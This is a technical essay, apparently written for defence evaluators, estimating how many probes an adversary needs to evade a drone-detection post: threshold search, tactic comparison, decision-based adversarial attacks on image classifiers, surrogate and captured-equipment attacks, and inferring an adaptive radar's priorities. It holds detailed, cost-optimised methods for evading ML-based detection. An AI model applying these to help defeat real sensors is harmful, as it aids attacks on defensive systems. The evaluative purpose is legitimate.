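In practice *p* isn't constant. If gusts make the quadcopter's true speed vary around the intended speed with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, a flight aimed 10 km/h above the minimum falls below it only 2 per cent of the time, but a flight aimed 2 km/h above falls below it 34 per cent of the time. The closer the search gets to the minimum, the less the enemy learns from each flight. Frazier and colleagues showed that the error then shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of probes. Even an ideal search would need about 40 flights near Tollgate's minimum to locate it with a standard error of 1 km/h, and about 160 for 0.5 km/h. However, an enemy that only wants to get past can stop early and fly 10 km/h below its best estimate, so variation in the inputs protects a system only where the enemy can't leave that margin.

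The minimum speed that a radar reports can also change. After a Chinese balloon crossed North America in early 2023, NORAD adjusted the speed filters on its radars, which its commander, General Glen VanHerck, called "velocity gates" in a briefing reported by DefenseScoop. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a NORAD officer told Canadian MPs that the change probably explained why radars had found further objects, but that it risked more false contacts from birds and dust. A change like this makes the enemy's earlier results misleading. If the enemy has recorded four more "ignored" results than "reacted" results at some speed, it needs a net eight "reacted" results to become equally sure of the opposite. At *p* = 0.2 that means about 13 more flights at that speed, and the enemy has to suspect a change before it flies them.

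Several posts with different settings lengthen the search much more. *Search using queries on indistinguishable items* (Braverman and Oshri, 2013) analyses a searcher who gets each reply from one of *k* thresholds, picked at random, and can't tell which. When there are fewer thresholds than the *n* possible settings, as is usual, the number of queries needed to find them all grows as *k*³ log *n*, so three thresholds take on the order of 27 times as many queries as one. The protection is smaller if the enemy only wants a speed below the lowest of the three.

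Binary search also requires a single crossing point. Suppose a fault made Tollgate blind at exactly one of the 128 speeds and alert at all the others. A reaction at 64 would not show whether the blind speed was higher or lower, so the enemy would have to try speeds one by one, about 64 of them on average. Wang and Dughmi use the same construction to show that clever queries don't help when the intervals are narrow. Learned classifiers can fail in isolated patches like this, and in those cases routine traffic at many different speeds may find the weakness as efficiently as a planned search.

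Finally, the enemy may have to launch several probes before any result comes back. A batch of *k* reliable probes splits the remaining range into *k* + 1 parts, so locating the minimum among 128 settings in one batch takes 127 flights. In the ledger, the enemy gets about 17 informative probes in each 15-day cycle. The first batch would narrow the 128 settings to eight at most, and seven probes from the second would locate the minimum. The search would take 24 probes and 30 days, whereas waiting for each result before the next flight would take only 7 probes but 105 days. Slow results make the enemy use more drones, but they may not delay the search much.

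### Choosing among tactics

An enemy can find out which of its tactics works best without locating the threshold. Suppose drones get through on 5 per cent of flights by the usual route and on 25 per cent when they fly low along a river. The enemy doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them by flying both routes.

The random error in a measured success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. To resolve a gap half as wide, the enemy therefore needs about four times as many. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of trials per group when the true success rates are *a* and *b*:

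n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits to 5 per cent the chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and z₂ = 1.28 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With success rates of 5 and 25 per cent, the enemy would need 10.5 × 0.235/0.04, or 62, flights per tactic. *Statistical primer* uses a slightly different approximation, which gives 65. If the river route succeeded on only 15 per cent of flights, the enemy would need 184 per tactic, and at 10 per cent it would need 578.

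Those standards suit a scientist who must convince sceptics, but a drone unit can settle for less. With ten flights of each tactic, the river route will have more successes 84 per cent of the time and tie 12 per cent of the time. An enemy that picks the leader, and tosses a coin after a tie, will therefore choose correctly about nine times in ten after 20 flights, rather than the 124 those standards require. An evaluator should work out both numbers, because the enemy could be sure of the difference after 124 flights, but 20 is a better guide to when its behaviour might change.

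The enemy also needs to observe less when comparing tactics. It has to learn whether a drone got through, but not which system reacted or why. It can therefore use many observations that the ledger excludes for lack of attribution, perhaps as many as 800 of the 2,000 encounters rather than 200. However, it learns only about the defence as a whole and can't tell how much of the result is due to Tollgate.

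### More than two tactics

An enemy choosing among several tactics faces a problem called best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that pay out at different unknown rates. A gambler wants to find the machine that pays best with as few pulls as possible.

The inverse-square rule carries over. Take five tactics that succeed on 25, 20, 15, 5 and 5 per cent of flights. The gaps from the best are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, and their inverse squares are 400, 100, 25 and 25. The runner-up alone accounts for 400 of the total of 550, so most of the effort goes into separating the top two. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, proved that the best achievable average cost is, within constant factors,

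(sum of inverse squared gaps) × (ln(1/δ) + gap entropy)

The gap entropy measures how widely the effort is spread over gaps of different sizes. In this example it is 0.76, while ln(1/δ) is 3.0 at 95 per cent confidence, so not knowing the gap sizes adds about a quarter to the estimated number of flights. The theorem covers normally distributed results rather than hits and misses and doesn't specify the constant factors, so an evaluator can use it to compare situations but not to count flights. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) gives the exact number of flights needed by an enemy that wants near-certainty, but that number isn't a simple sum of inverse squares of the gaps.

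An enemy that flew all five tactics 62 times each would need 310 flights. It can avoid many of those flights by dropping bad tactics early. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the usual method, successive elimination, in which the enemy keeps flying every remaining tactic and drops one as soon as the upper end of its confidence interval falls below the lower end of another's. Medical researchers also use a cruder rule that drops the worst treatment at fixed points in a trial. *A Multi‐Stage Drop‐the‐Loser Design With Superiority Boundaries* (Greenstreet, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of ending the trial early once every remaining treatment beats the control.

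Suppose that the enemy drops the worst tactic after 16 flights of each, the next after 32 and the next after 48, and flies the last two 62 times. That takes 16 + 32 + 48 + 62 + 62 = 220 flights, 29 per cent fewer than flying all five tactics 62 times. An unlucky start could eliminate the best tactic, but if it succeeds on 25 per cent of flights and the other four on 5 per cent, the chance of losing it at the first cut is below 1 per cent. Better rules for dropping tactics save more flights. In simulations with five yes-or-no options and a 95 per cent accuracy target, *Guaranteed Fixed-Confidence Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports an average of about 314 trials for its elimination method, against 423 for the best of the earlier methods.

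Elimination doesn't reduce the number of flights needed to separate tactics with nearly equal rates. By the formula above, telling 24 per cent from 25 per cent would take about 39,000 flights per tactic. This shouldn't reassure the defender, because an enemy that picks the wrong one loses only one percentage point. The defender needs to estimate how long the enemy would take to discard the tactics that clearly fail.

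All these counts assume independent flights and fixed success rates. Drones in one raid share the same weather and the same alert gunners, so their results tend to be correlated. Naqvi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the count by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the size of a group and ICC is the correlation within it. With 20 drones to a raid, one tactic per raid and a correlation of only 0.05, the requirement nearly doubles, from 62 flights per tactic to 121. An enemy can avoid most of this increase by flying both tactics in every raid, so that the shared conditions largely cancel out. This also keeps gradual improvements in the defence from making whichever tactic it tried first look better. Parallel launches do little harm here, because the enemy can fly a whole comparison before seeing any result and lose only the flights it would have saved by eliminating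 weaker tactics early.

### Several features at once

Tollgate's score combines tone, echo and steadiness, so learning its full rule means finding a flat boundary in three dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, explain why the number of probes needed grows with the number of dimensions, *d*. Describing such a boundary accurately enough to misclassify at most a share ε of inputs takes about *d* log₂(1/ε) bits, and each reply provides at most one bit. An error rate of one in 128 therefore requires roughly 21 reliable probes for Tollgate and 140 for a linear classifier with 20 features. At *p* = 0.2, the figures rise to about 76 and 500. These are rough minimums, since the theory leaves out constant factors.

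The enemy also needs an example of each output to start from. If Tollgate ignored only one drone in 50, finding the first ignored one by chance would take about 50 flights. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a learner who already has a few examples of the rare class doesn't need this initial search. An enemy will often have such examples from ordinary operations.

A more serious obstacle is that the enemy can achieve the low probe counts only if it can produce any combination of features. On real drones, changing one feature can change another. A new propeller changes the tone and may also change the steadiness. Nor can the enemy order a quadcopter with an echo of exactly 5.3. If it can only choose among the drones it has, its situation is closer to pool-based learning. For boundaries in two or more dimensions, Wang and Dughmi put the number of probes this requires on the order of 1/ε,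 which means a hundred or more for Tollgate instead of about 20.

But like the attacker Lowd and Meek described, the enemy seldom needs the whole boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) studies a broad family of classifiers for which the number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. Finding an input that passes and is close to the one the attacker prefers avoids that growth. At Tollgate, the enemy could keep the same airframe and route, holding echo at 5 and steadiness at 7, and vary only the motor noise. The boundary is then a single threshold, a tone of 4.2, which binary search can again find. An airframe with an echo of 6 would move the threshold to 3.6, but an enemy that buys one model in bulk may never need to know that. An evaluator estimating the number of probes should therefore count only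 the features that the enemy can and needs to vary, which may be far fewer than the classifier uses.

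## Counting the probes needed to disguise an image or signal

An enemy that varies only motor noise has one number to adjust, but against a camera or a microphone it may have thousands. The photographs in most laboratory experiments contain about 150,000 numbers each, one per pixel for each of three colours, and the attacker can change every one separately. Learning even a flat boundary in that many dimensions to one part in 128 would take *d* log₂(1/ε) bits, which means more than a million queries. Published attacks succeed with a few dozen to a few thousand queries because they look for a single input that passes and still resembles the original.

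### How a decision-based attack works

The method is easiest to follow with two measurements. Suppose the enemy wants the smallest change that will get its loud quadcopter past Tollgate, and can alter both tone (now 8) and echo (now 5). It knows that a version with a tone of 2 and the same echo passes. It runs a binary search between the two versions and finds the boundary at a tone of 4.2, a change of 3.8 points. It then makes small changes in tone and echo around that point and notes which ones flip the output. From the results it learns that the score falls fastest when tone and echo drop together in a ratio of 5 to 3. The enemy starts again from the original drone, moves in that direction, and reaches the boundary at a tone of 5.2 and an echo of 3.3. The straight-line change is now 3.3 points instead of 3.8.

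A flat boundary in *d* dimensions is typically about √*d* times farther away in a random direction than in the best one. That factor is only about 1.4 in two dimensions but nearly 400 for a photograph with 150,000, so finding the slope helps much more with the photograph. Real boundaries curve, so the attacker has to measure, re-estimate the slope and move again many times.

Most decision-based attacks are variations on this loop, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. HopSkipJump, one of the best known, spends more than 90 per cent of its queries on the slope. It takes *n* small random steps r₁ to rₙ from a point on the boundary and computes

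direction = (1/n) × (z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + zₙrₙ)

where each z is +1 if the step produced the wanted decision and −1 if it did not. Another attack, RayS, skips the slope. It shifts every pixel by the same amount, some up and some down, then reverses the shift in one rectangular block at a time and keeps any reversal that brings the boundary closer.

### Query counts from 2017 to 2026

The first decision-based attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti and colleagues compared it with its successors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured both the overall change to a picture (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) and the largest change to any single pixel.

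| Attack | Measure of change | Median queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Overall | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Overall | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Overall | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | Largest | 328 | 74% |

The figures of 1,752 and 328 are not comparable because they come from different measures. On the same measure, RayS needed about an eleventh of HopSkipJump's queries. The 2017 attack appears here with 4,555 queries instead of 100,000, presumably because the comparison accepted larger changes. A query count is hard to interpret without knowing how large a change the researchers allowed.

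The number of queries needed has since fallen much further. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could change each pixel by up to 5 per cent of the brightness range, against about 3 per cent in the 2023 comparison. It fooled a standard ImageNet classifier on 55 per cent of pictures within 50 queries and on all of them within 3,000. Its median was 39 queries, compared with 263 for RayS under the same limit. A second version, with one setting chosen in advance, fooled the classifier on a fifth of the pictures within five queries.

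Most of the gain comes from a better first guess. Image classifiers tend to be sensitive to particular spatial frequencies (coarse or fine patterns), and the image itself gives a fair indication of which ones. Liu and colleagues use the image's statistics to choose a starting direction before making any query. Prior intelligence similarly shortens a search for a speed threshold. An evaluator should therefore ask what an enemy already knows about sensors of this general kind, since that knowledge reduces the number of probes needed.

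The attack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, where the median was between 4 and 23 queries, depending on the service, the version of the attack and the permitted change to the image. Against an object detector, which has to find things in a scene as well as name them, one version succeeded on 43.5 per cent of pictures within 50 queries. Models trained on attacked images were harder to fool. On ImageNet, the attack beat one such model on about half of the pictures within 1,000 queries, compared with 97.5 per cent for the ordinary classifier.

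Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still described the number of queries as "a major obstacle to practical deployment" in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. They sought the smallest overall change to an image, a stricter goal than staying under a fixed limit per pixel.

The number of probes also depends on the attacker's aim. An enemy that wants its drone ignored can use any wrong answer that leads to "ignore", but one that wants a system with many classes to report an airliner needs that particular answer. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder this makes the first step. The test drew a line from each picture in a direction suggested by an unrelated image and checked whether it ever reached the chosen class. It did so 21 per cent of the time with ten classes, 3.6 per cent with a hundred and 0.5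 per cent on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Using directions taken from an example of the chosen class raised the ImageNet figure to 10 per cent. Low probe counts for causing any error should not be assumed to hold for impersonation, although an enemy with recordings of the thing it wants to imitate starts with a large advantage.

### When a flagged probe costs a drone

A flagged query is one that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants to avoid. A social-media site may suspend an account for uploading flagged pictures, and Tollgate's gunner may shoot down a flagged drone. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure an attack by

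cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × flagged cost

In every row of their comparison, at least half of the queries were flagged, because both the binary search and the slope estimate work close to the boundary, where about half of all inputs fall on the wrong side.

Suppose Tollgate's owners add a camera, and the enemy tries out painted patterns on its drones. Each flight costs $200 in transport and crew time, and each flagged flight also costs a $2,000 drone. The query counts used here come from a test that Debenedetti and colleagues ran on a commercial detector of explicit images. RayS used 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and a modified version used 311, 79 of them flagged. At the enemy's prices, RayS would cost 225 × $200 + 172 × $2,000, or $389,000, and the modified version would cost about $220,000. The modified version needs 86 more flights but loses 93 fewer drones,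 so it is cheaper whenever a drone costs more than a flight.

The modification changes how the attack measures distance. For example, an enemy may have a heavy disguise that always gets a drone past a post, with 128 grades between that disguise and none at all, and want to know how much of it can come off. Binary search tests the middle grade first and loses a drone on about half its flights. The modified attack starts from the full disguise and removes one grade at a time until the post reacts, so it loses only one drone but takes many flights.

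Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, worked out a compromise for any ratio of costs. If a flagged query costs *c* times as much as an unflagged one, their search tests the point 1/(*c* + 1) of the way from the safe end, and repeats this on whatever range remains. Here a flagged flight costs $2,200 in all and an unflagged one $200, so *c* is 11 and the first test removes about a twelfth of the disguise. If all 128 grades are equally likely to be the limit, the average results are:

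| Search | Flights | Drones lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 7 | 3.5 | $8,400 |
| Remove one grade at a time | 64.5 | 1 | $14,900 |
| Split the range by the cost ratio | 13.7 | 1.7 | $6,200 |

Salmani and colleagues also adapted the slope estimate. They took the random steps from a point slightly inside the safe region, so that fewer were flagged, and gave the rare flagged ones more weight. When each flagged query counted as 100 or 1,000 unflagged ones, this made the changes to the input roughly 40 per cent smaller for the same total count. The gains were slight when each flagged query counted as only 2 or 5.

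For drones the ratio will often be low. Tollgate's gunner fires on 60 per cent of the drones that the post flags and hits one in three of those, so one flagged flight in five loses its drone. The average loss is $400, which makes a flagged flight three times as expensive as an unflagged one. At that ratio, binary search is within about 10 per cent of the best possible cost. A more accurate gun would stop more drones and also raise the average cost of a flagged flight.

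To keep the overall change small, the stealthiest attacks of 2023 made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries as the original attacks. Salmani and colleagues estimated around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones, and calculated that an attacker on the social network X would use up 10 accounts on the flagged queries and about 400 on the rest. No drone unit could fly that many sorties, so an evaluator can ignore this kind of attack in the field. But some probes need no extra sorties, because the enemy can also learn something when a drone on a real mission passes the post unharmed and goes on to reach its target.

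### From queries to physical presentations

All these counts come from digital queries, which bypass the sensor. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that a camera may not accurately capture small changes in a complex real scene.

Even rounding pixel values hinders these attacks. RayS normally measures distance to a thousandth of the brightness range, but the commercial detector accepted only ordinary image files, whose smallest step is 1/255. The attacks on it did not get the changes below about an eighth of the range, which people could notice. Debenedetti and colleagues thought the coarser steps were the likely reason. Wind, light and camera noise interfere more than rounding does. HopSkipJump depends on comparing tiny steps, and when the scene shifts by more than a step between two presentations, the result of the comparison is close to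 random.

Researchers can avoid the difficulty by searching digitally and making only the finished product. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*. They imagined an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the counting software reads it as filled. After running black-box attacks against eight classifiers, they printed and scanned 20,000 of the resulting images. The attacks worked less well in print than in digital form, and the difference was larger for black-box attacks than for white-box attacks. Patterns found by observing a classifier's decisions thus seem to survive printing less well than patterns computed from the model itself.

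The 20,000 is a count of finished patterns, though, not of the presentations a search would take. *GRAPHITE* (2020) designs stickers from label-only queries and reports needing orders of magnitude fewer queries than comparable methods, but these are queries to a model, not stickers held up to a camera.

An evaluator who has no measured count of real presentations can make a rough estimate from a query count. Liu and colleagues needed 39 queries for a typical picture. If observers misread one reaction in five, an enemy that flies each pattern five times and goes by the majority will get about 6 per cent of the results wrong. The search then takes 39 × 5 = 195 informative probes, almost all of the 200 in the ledger for Tollgate's 180-day campaign. With RayS, it would take more than 1,300.

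Both figures rest on assumptions that favor the enemy, namely that it can paint whatever pattern the next query calls for, that the pattern looks the same from every angle, and that the attack tolerates the remaining errors. Digital attacks can also alter the sky around a drone, which paint cannot. However, the enemy does not need to hide the change from people, because nobody at Tollgate inspects a drone's paintwork before the software has classified it. The enemy can therefore use much bolder patterns than the laboratory limits allow, and bolder patterns usually take fewer queries to find.

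Delay slows the binary search more than the slope estimate. The enemy can choose all the random steps of a slope estimate in advance and test them in one batch of flights, but each test in a binary search depends on the result of the one before. With results arriving every 15 days, an attack that alternates between the two may complete only a few rounds in a campaign, however many drones the enemy can afford.

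### Surrogate models and captured equipment

An enemy can avoid most of those flights by searching on a substitute model, because an input that fools one model often fools another that does the same job. This effect is called transfer. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) gave an early demonstration, in which printed pictures designed to fool one image classifier also fooled a different one running on a phone. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) describes a way to attack voice-controlled devices without querying the target. It also reports that room echoes and distortion in the loudspeaker and microphone greatly affect whether such an attack works.

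The enemy can build a surrogate from its own recordings of its own drones. This requires no field probes, but the surrogate may differ from the real system in ways the enemy cannot see. The enemy can also train the surrogate on the target's reactions. Acharya and colleagues used a method of this type, in which the attacker has the target label a set of images, trains a surrogate on those labels, generates new images that shift the surrogate's decisions, has the target label those too, and repeats. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the training set needs flagged examples as well as unflagged ones, so some of the attacker's queries must still be flagged. Tollgate's ledger would supply 200 labelled examples, which could be enough to imitate a rule based on three measurements but is very few for training an image classifier from scratch.

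A captured post is the best surrogate because it is the same system. Tamper protection may stop the enemy from reading the software, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that decision-based attacks suit an attacker who holds a device but cannot open its model. The enemy can put a pattern in front of the captured camera and see whether the barrel moves, without losing anything. At one presentation a minute, 39 queries take less than an hour, HopSkipJump's 1,752 take 29 hours, and the first attack's 100,000 take about ten weeks. The presentations are still physical and noisy, but the enemy can easily repeat them.

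After that, the enemy needs field probes only to confirm the patterns it has found. Suppose that three-quarters of the patterns that fool the surrogate also fool the fielded system, and that a post that recognises a drone still looks inert on 28 per cent of passes. One inert pass then raises the enemy's confidence in a pattern from 75 to 91 per cent, and a second raises it to 97. Two informative probes thus replace nearly two hundred. Evaluators should therefore keep separate estimates for enemies with and without a good surrogate, and switch to the first as soon as a post goes missing.

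Transfer can succeed much less often than three times in four. Liu and colleagues observe that attacks relying on a surrogate are much less effective when the two models differ in architecture or data, although training several surrogates together helps. In the ballot experiment, one of the eight classifiers was a transformer, a newer architecture than the attackers' surrogate. With changes too small to notice, five of the six transfer attacks never fooled it, even in digital form, and the sixth did so about 5 per cent of the time. Three attacks that queried the transformer directly fooled it about half the time under the same restriction. A software update that replaces the architecture may therefore make a captured post much less useful to an attacker, whereas a minor update may not.

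### RAND's case for infeasibility

A study by Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation RAND contains both the strongest evidence that surrogates work well and the best-known argument that such attacks are impractical. In their experiment, an attacker with no inside knowledge did nearly as much damage as one with full knowledge, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 18 per cent instead of 8. Keeping any one of the training data, architecture or parameters secret gave the defender very little protection. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent when the attacker knew everything but the parameters, 15 per cent when the attacker knew only the architecture, and 16 per cent when the attacker knew only the training data.

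The experiment probably overstates what an outsider can do. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these are so uniform that the attacker's substitute ended up very similar to the target. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy fell to 20 per cent instead of 18. Blur is a mild change compared with the difference an enemy would introduce by filming its own drones through its own cameras. The target was also a simple network, far less accurate than others available for the same pictures. Transfer almost completely failed against the ballot transformer, which shows that the result depends heavily on the pairing of models and the size of the permitted change.

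They argue that such attacks are infeasible mainly because they are hard to deliver. An enemy that wants to alter pixels digitally must first break into the defender's network, where it could do more damage in other ways. Otherwise it has to change the physical object. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a Jeep, printed patches and a camera drone flying at up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. In digital tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. In the desert, the patches interfered with the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They estimated that a patch would have to be the size of a football field to work against surveillance aircraft at operational distances.

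The two results are compatible. The first suggests that an attacker often does not need inside knowledge, and the second suggests that even complete knowledge is of little use if the sensor cannot resolve the pattern. The second is more useful to evaluators because they can measure a sensor's resolution at its working range.

It also limits how far the conclusion extends. A drone approaching Tollgate comes close, and its owner can partly control the angle and distance from which the camera sees it by choosing its route. The Jeep's patches were also designed in advance, and nobody revised them after each flight based on what had worked, as a probing enemy would.

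One supporting argument is weaker than the field test. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at 30 frames a second, even a patch that works on 99 per cent of video frames would let the vehicle be recognised every 3.3 seconds. They note that this assumes errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. If each second of video counts as one independent observation, the interval grows to 100 seconds, which may be longer than the drone is in range.

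Zhang and colleagues also compared an optimised attack on voice recordings with cruder ones. The accuracy of software that identifies speakers fell from 82 per cent to 70 per cent under the optimised attack, to 56 per cent when they added static, and to 32 per cent when they lowered the sampling rate. But the optimised attack was built to defeat software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. They also mention a newer black-box attack on speaker recognition that succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time over the air, though under laboratory conditions, and thought that attacks on audio might be approaching operational relevance.

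More recent support for their view is only partly independent. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, from Sandia National Laboratories, agree that academic attacks may fail in real situations and that breaking into the system is often more practical for someone with network access. But for the first point they cite two earlier works, one of which appears to be the RAND study.

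The infeasibility argument is therefore most convincing for optimised patterns against distant cameras, especially where radar or another sensor checks the result. It applies much less to a short-range post with a single type of sensor, and it offers no reassurance about crude measures, which worked better than the optimised attack in RAND's own audio test. Before relying on the argument, Tollgate's owners would need to repeat the Jeep test at the distances where their camera makes its decisions, and let the attackers repaint the drone between flights.

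## Inferring how an adaptive radar sets its priorities

The probe counts so far apply when the enemy sees one of two reactions, such as a barrel that moves or stays still. A cognitive radar, by contrast, adapts its transmissions to whatever it is tracking. It can change the shape of its pulses (the waveform), how long it keeps its beam on an object (the dwell time) and how often it returns the beam to that object (the revisit rate). A drone with a radar receiver can measure these changes, so one probe may yield several numbers instead of a single yes or no.

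The enemy can try to work out from those numbers how the radar divides its effort among the objects it tracks. Knowing these priorities, the enemy could send a mix of traffic that testers did not expect, so that the radar spends little effort on the drone that matters. Tollgate's current radar does not adapt in this way, so suppose its owners replace it with a cognitive one.

### Treating the radar as a shopper

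*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) uses a method from economics called revealed preferences. An economist who knows what a shopper bought, and at what prices, can check whether any stable set of tastes explains the purchases. Recovering a goal from behaviour is also called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual versions assume that a goal exists, but this method tests for one first.

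For a radar, a consumer's tastes become a utility, the score its software tries to maximize. The quantities it buys are the time it spends on each drone, and a drone's price is how precisely the radar can already predict its movement. A drone that flies straight is easy to predict and has a high price, while one that weaves has a low price, so the enemy sets the prices by choosing how its drones fly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues assume that price times time, summed over all the drones, cannot exceed a fixed budget, which gives the radar an incentive to spend more time on the weaving drones.

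They also describe a single-drone version, in which the radar divides its effort between measuring different aspects of the drone's motion. With a simple pulse, doubling the length quadruples the variance of the range measurement and cuts the variance of the speed measurement to a quarter. The pulse length therefore indicates whether the radar currently favours range or speed.

### A worked example

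The enemy flies two drones, A and B, past Tollgate. On flight 1, A weaves and B flies straight. On flight 2, they swap. Receivers on both drones record how much beam time each drone gets, in arbitrary units.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Time on A | Time on B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Flight 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

On flight 1, the radar could have chosen the 3-and-2 split from flight 2, which would have used 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 units of its budget. It chose the 6-and-1 split instead, which used 8, so any utility that explains its behaviour must be higher for 6 and 1 than for 3 and 2. On flight 2, the 6-and-1 split would have needed 13 units, which was over budget, so choosing 3 and 2 does not contradict the first choice and the data pass the test.

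Suppose another radar behaves the same way on flight 2 but gives A 2 units and B 3 units on flight 1, again at a cost of 8. The flight 2 split would have cost only 7 on flight 1, and the flight 1 split would have cost only 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 on flight 2. The data fail the test because the radar would have to rate each split above the other, which is impossible under any utility that rises with tracking time.

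With more flights, a contradiction can run through a long chain of choices. Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, covers every such case. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, states it for radars. A utility that explains all the data exists if and only if every flight *k* can be given a number φₖ and a positive number λₖ such that, for every pair of flights *k* and *s*,

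φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ × (cost of split *s* at flight *k*'s prices − cost of split *k* at flight *k*'s prices)

Here φₖ is the utility of the split on flight *k*, and λₖ is roughly the utility that one more unit of budget would have added. In the example that passes, the two inequalities are φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ 5λ₂. If both λs are 1 and φ₂ is 0, any φ₁ from 1 to 5 satisfies both. In the example that fails, the inequalities are φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

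For *N* flights there are about *N*² inequalities in 2*N* unknowns, so 50 flights give roughly 2,500 inequalities and 100 unknowns. Ordinary linear-programming software can solve a problem of that size. The solution also yields a utility:

U = the smallest, over all flights *k*, of φₖ + λₖ × (cost of the split at flight *k*'s prices − 8)

With φ₁ set to 3, the utility is the smaller of A + 2B − 5 and 2A + B − 8, where A and B now stand for the time on each drone. It equals 3 for the flight 1 split and 0 for the flight 2 split, and no feasible split on either flight scores higher. But φ₁ = 2 fits equally well. The enemy therefore gets a set of utilities, and Krishnamurthy argues that a single best-fit estimate is not useful.

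The enemy can still use the set to make a prediction. Suppose both drones next fly the same pattern, at a price of 1.6 each, so that the radar has 5 units of time to divide. The radar could choose the 3-and-2 split again. Giving A less than 3 would conflict with its choice on flight 2, when it chose 3 and 2 even though the new split would have totaled less than 8 at that flight's prices. The enemy can therefore predict that A will get at least 3 of the 5 units. Without the earlier flights, it could not have ruled out any value from 0 to 5.

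### How many flights the inference takes

Passing the test after two flights is weak evidence that the radar has priorities. If a radar had none and divided its budget at random, its choices would contradict each other only if A got less than 2.67 units on flight 1 and more than 2.67 on flight 2. Each has a one-in-three chance, so the radar would pass eight times out of nine. After ten flights at each pair of prices, it would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. The enemy has to vary its drones' manoeuvres, because choices made at identical prices can never contradict each other.

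Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated 50 randomly chosen probes against radars with three different utilities. All three radars passed the test, and the recovered utilities reflected their different priorities. For example, a radar that maximised the sum of its two precisions devoted all its resources to whichever precision took fewer resources to increase. Radars that responded at random failed the test with high probability.

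Those simulations assumed perfect measurement. When the enemy mismeasures the beam time, a radar with stable priorities can appear inconsistent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore compute the smallest allowance that, added to every cost difference, would make the data consistent with stable priorities. They then simulate the measurement errors to see how often noise alone would require an allowance that large. If it rarely would, the enemy concludes that the radar has no stable priorities. The enemy can cap the chance of wrongly reaching this conclusion, for instance at 5 per cent.

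The failing example needs an allowance of 1. If each of the enemy's measurements has a standard error of 0.1 units, noise produces a discrepancy that large only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the enemy can safely reject the hypothesis. If the standard error is 0.5 units, noise produces one about half the time, and the two flights are inconclusive.

Noise also makes the opposite mistake more likely, because a test that allows generously for noise can accept random behaviour as purposeful. In a simulation with three drones, 20 rounds of probing and a standard error of 0.1 in each drone's share of beam time, the test initially accepted almost every random radar as purposeful. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then adjusted the manoeuvres over 200 steps. At each step they picked a random small change to all the manoeuvres, estimated the error rate for that change and for its reverse, and moved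 in the better direction. By the end, the test accepted only about 20 per cent of the random radars.

That improvement would be very hard to obtain in the field, because each step compared two sets of manoeuvres over 100 trials of 20 rounds, and the whole process took 800,000 rounds. An enemy would have to choose its manoeuvres on a simulator, and they would work as well against the real radar only if the simulator's assumptions about noise and behaviour were right.

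As with decision boundaries, the enemy may need only a partial answer. Finding out only whether the radar favours A over B takes far fewer flights, because the enemy can fly both in the same way and compare their beam time. Suppose the radar gives A 60 per cent and B 40 per cent, and on each flight the enemy measures each share with an independent standard error of 0.1. Averaging over four flights measures the difference of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.07, which is enough for a fairly confident answer.

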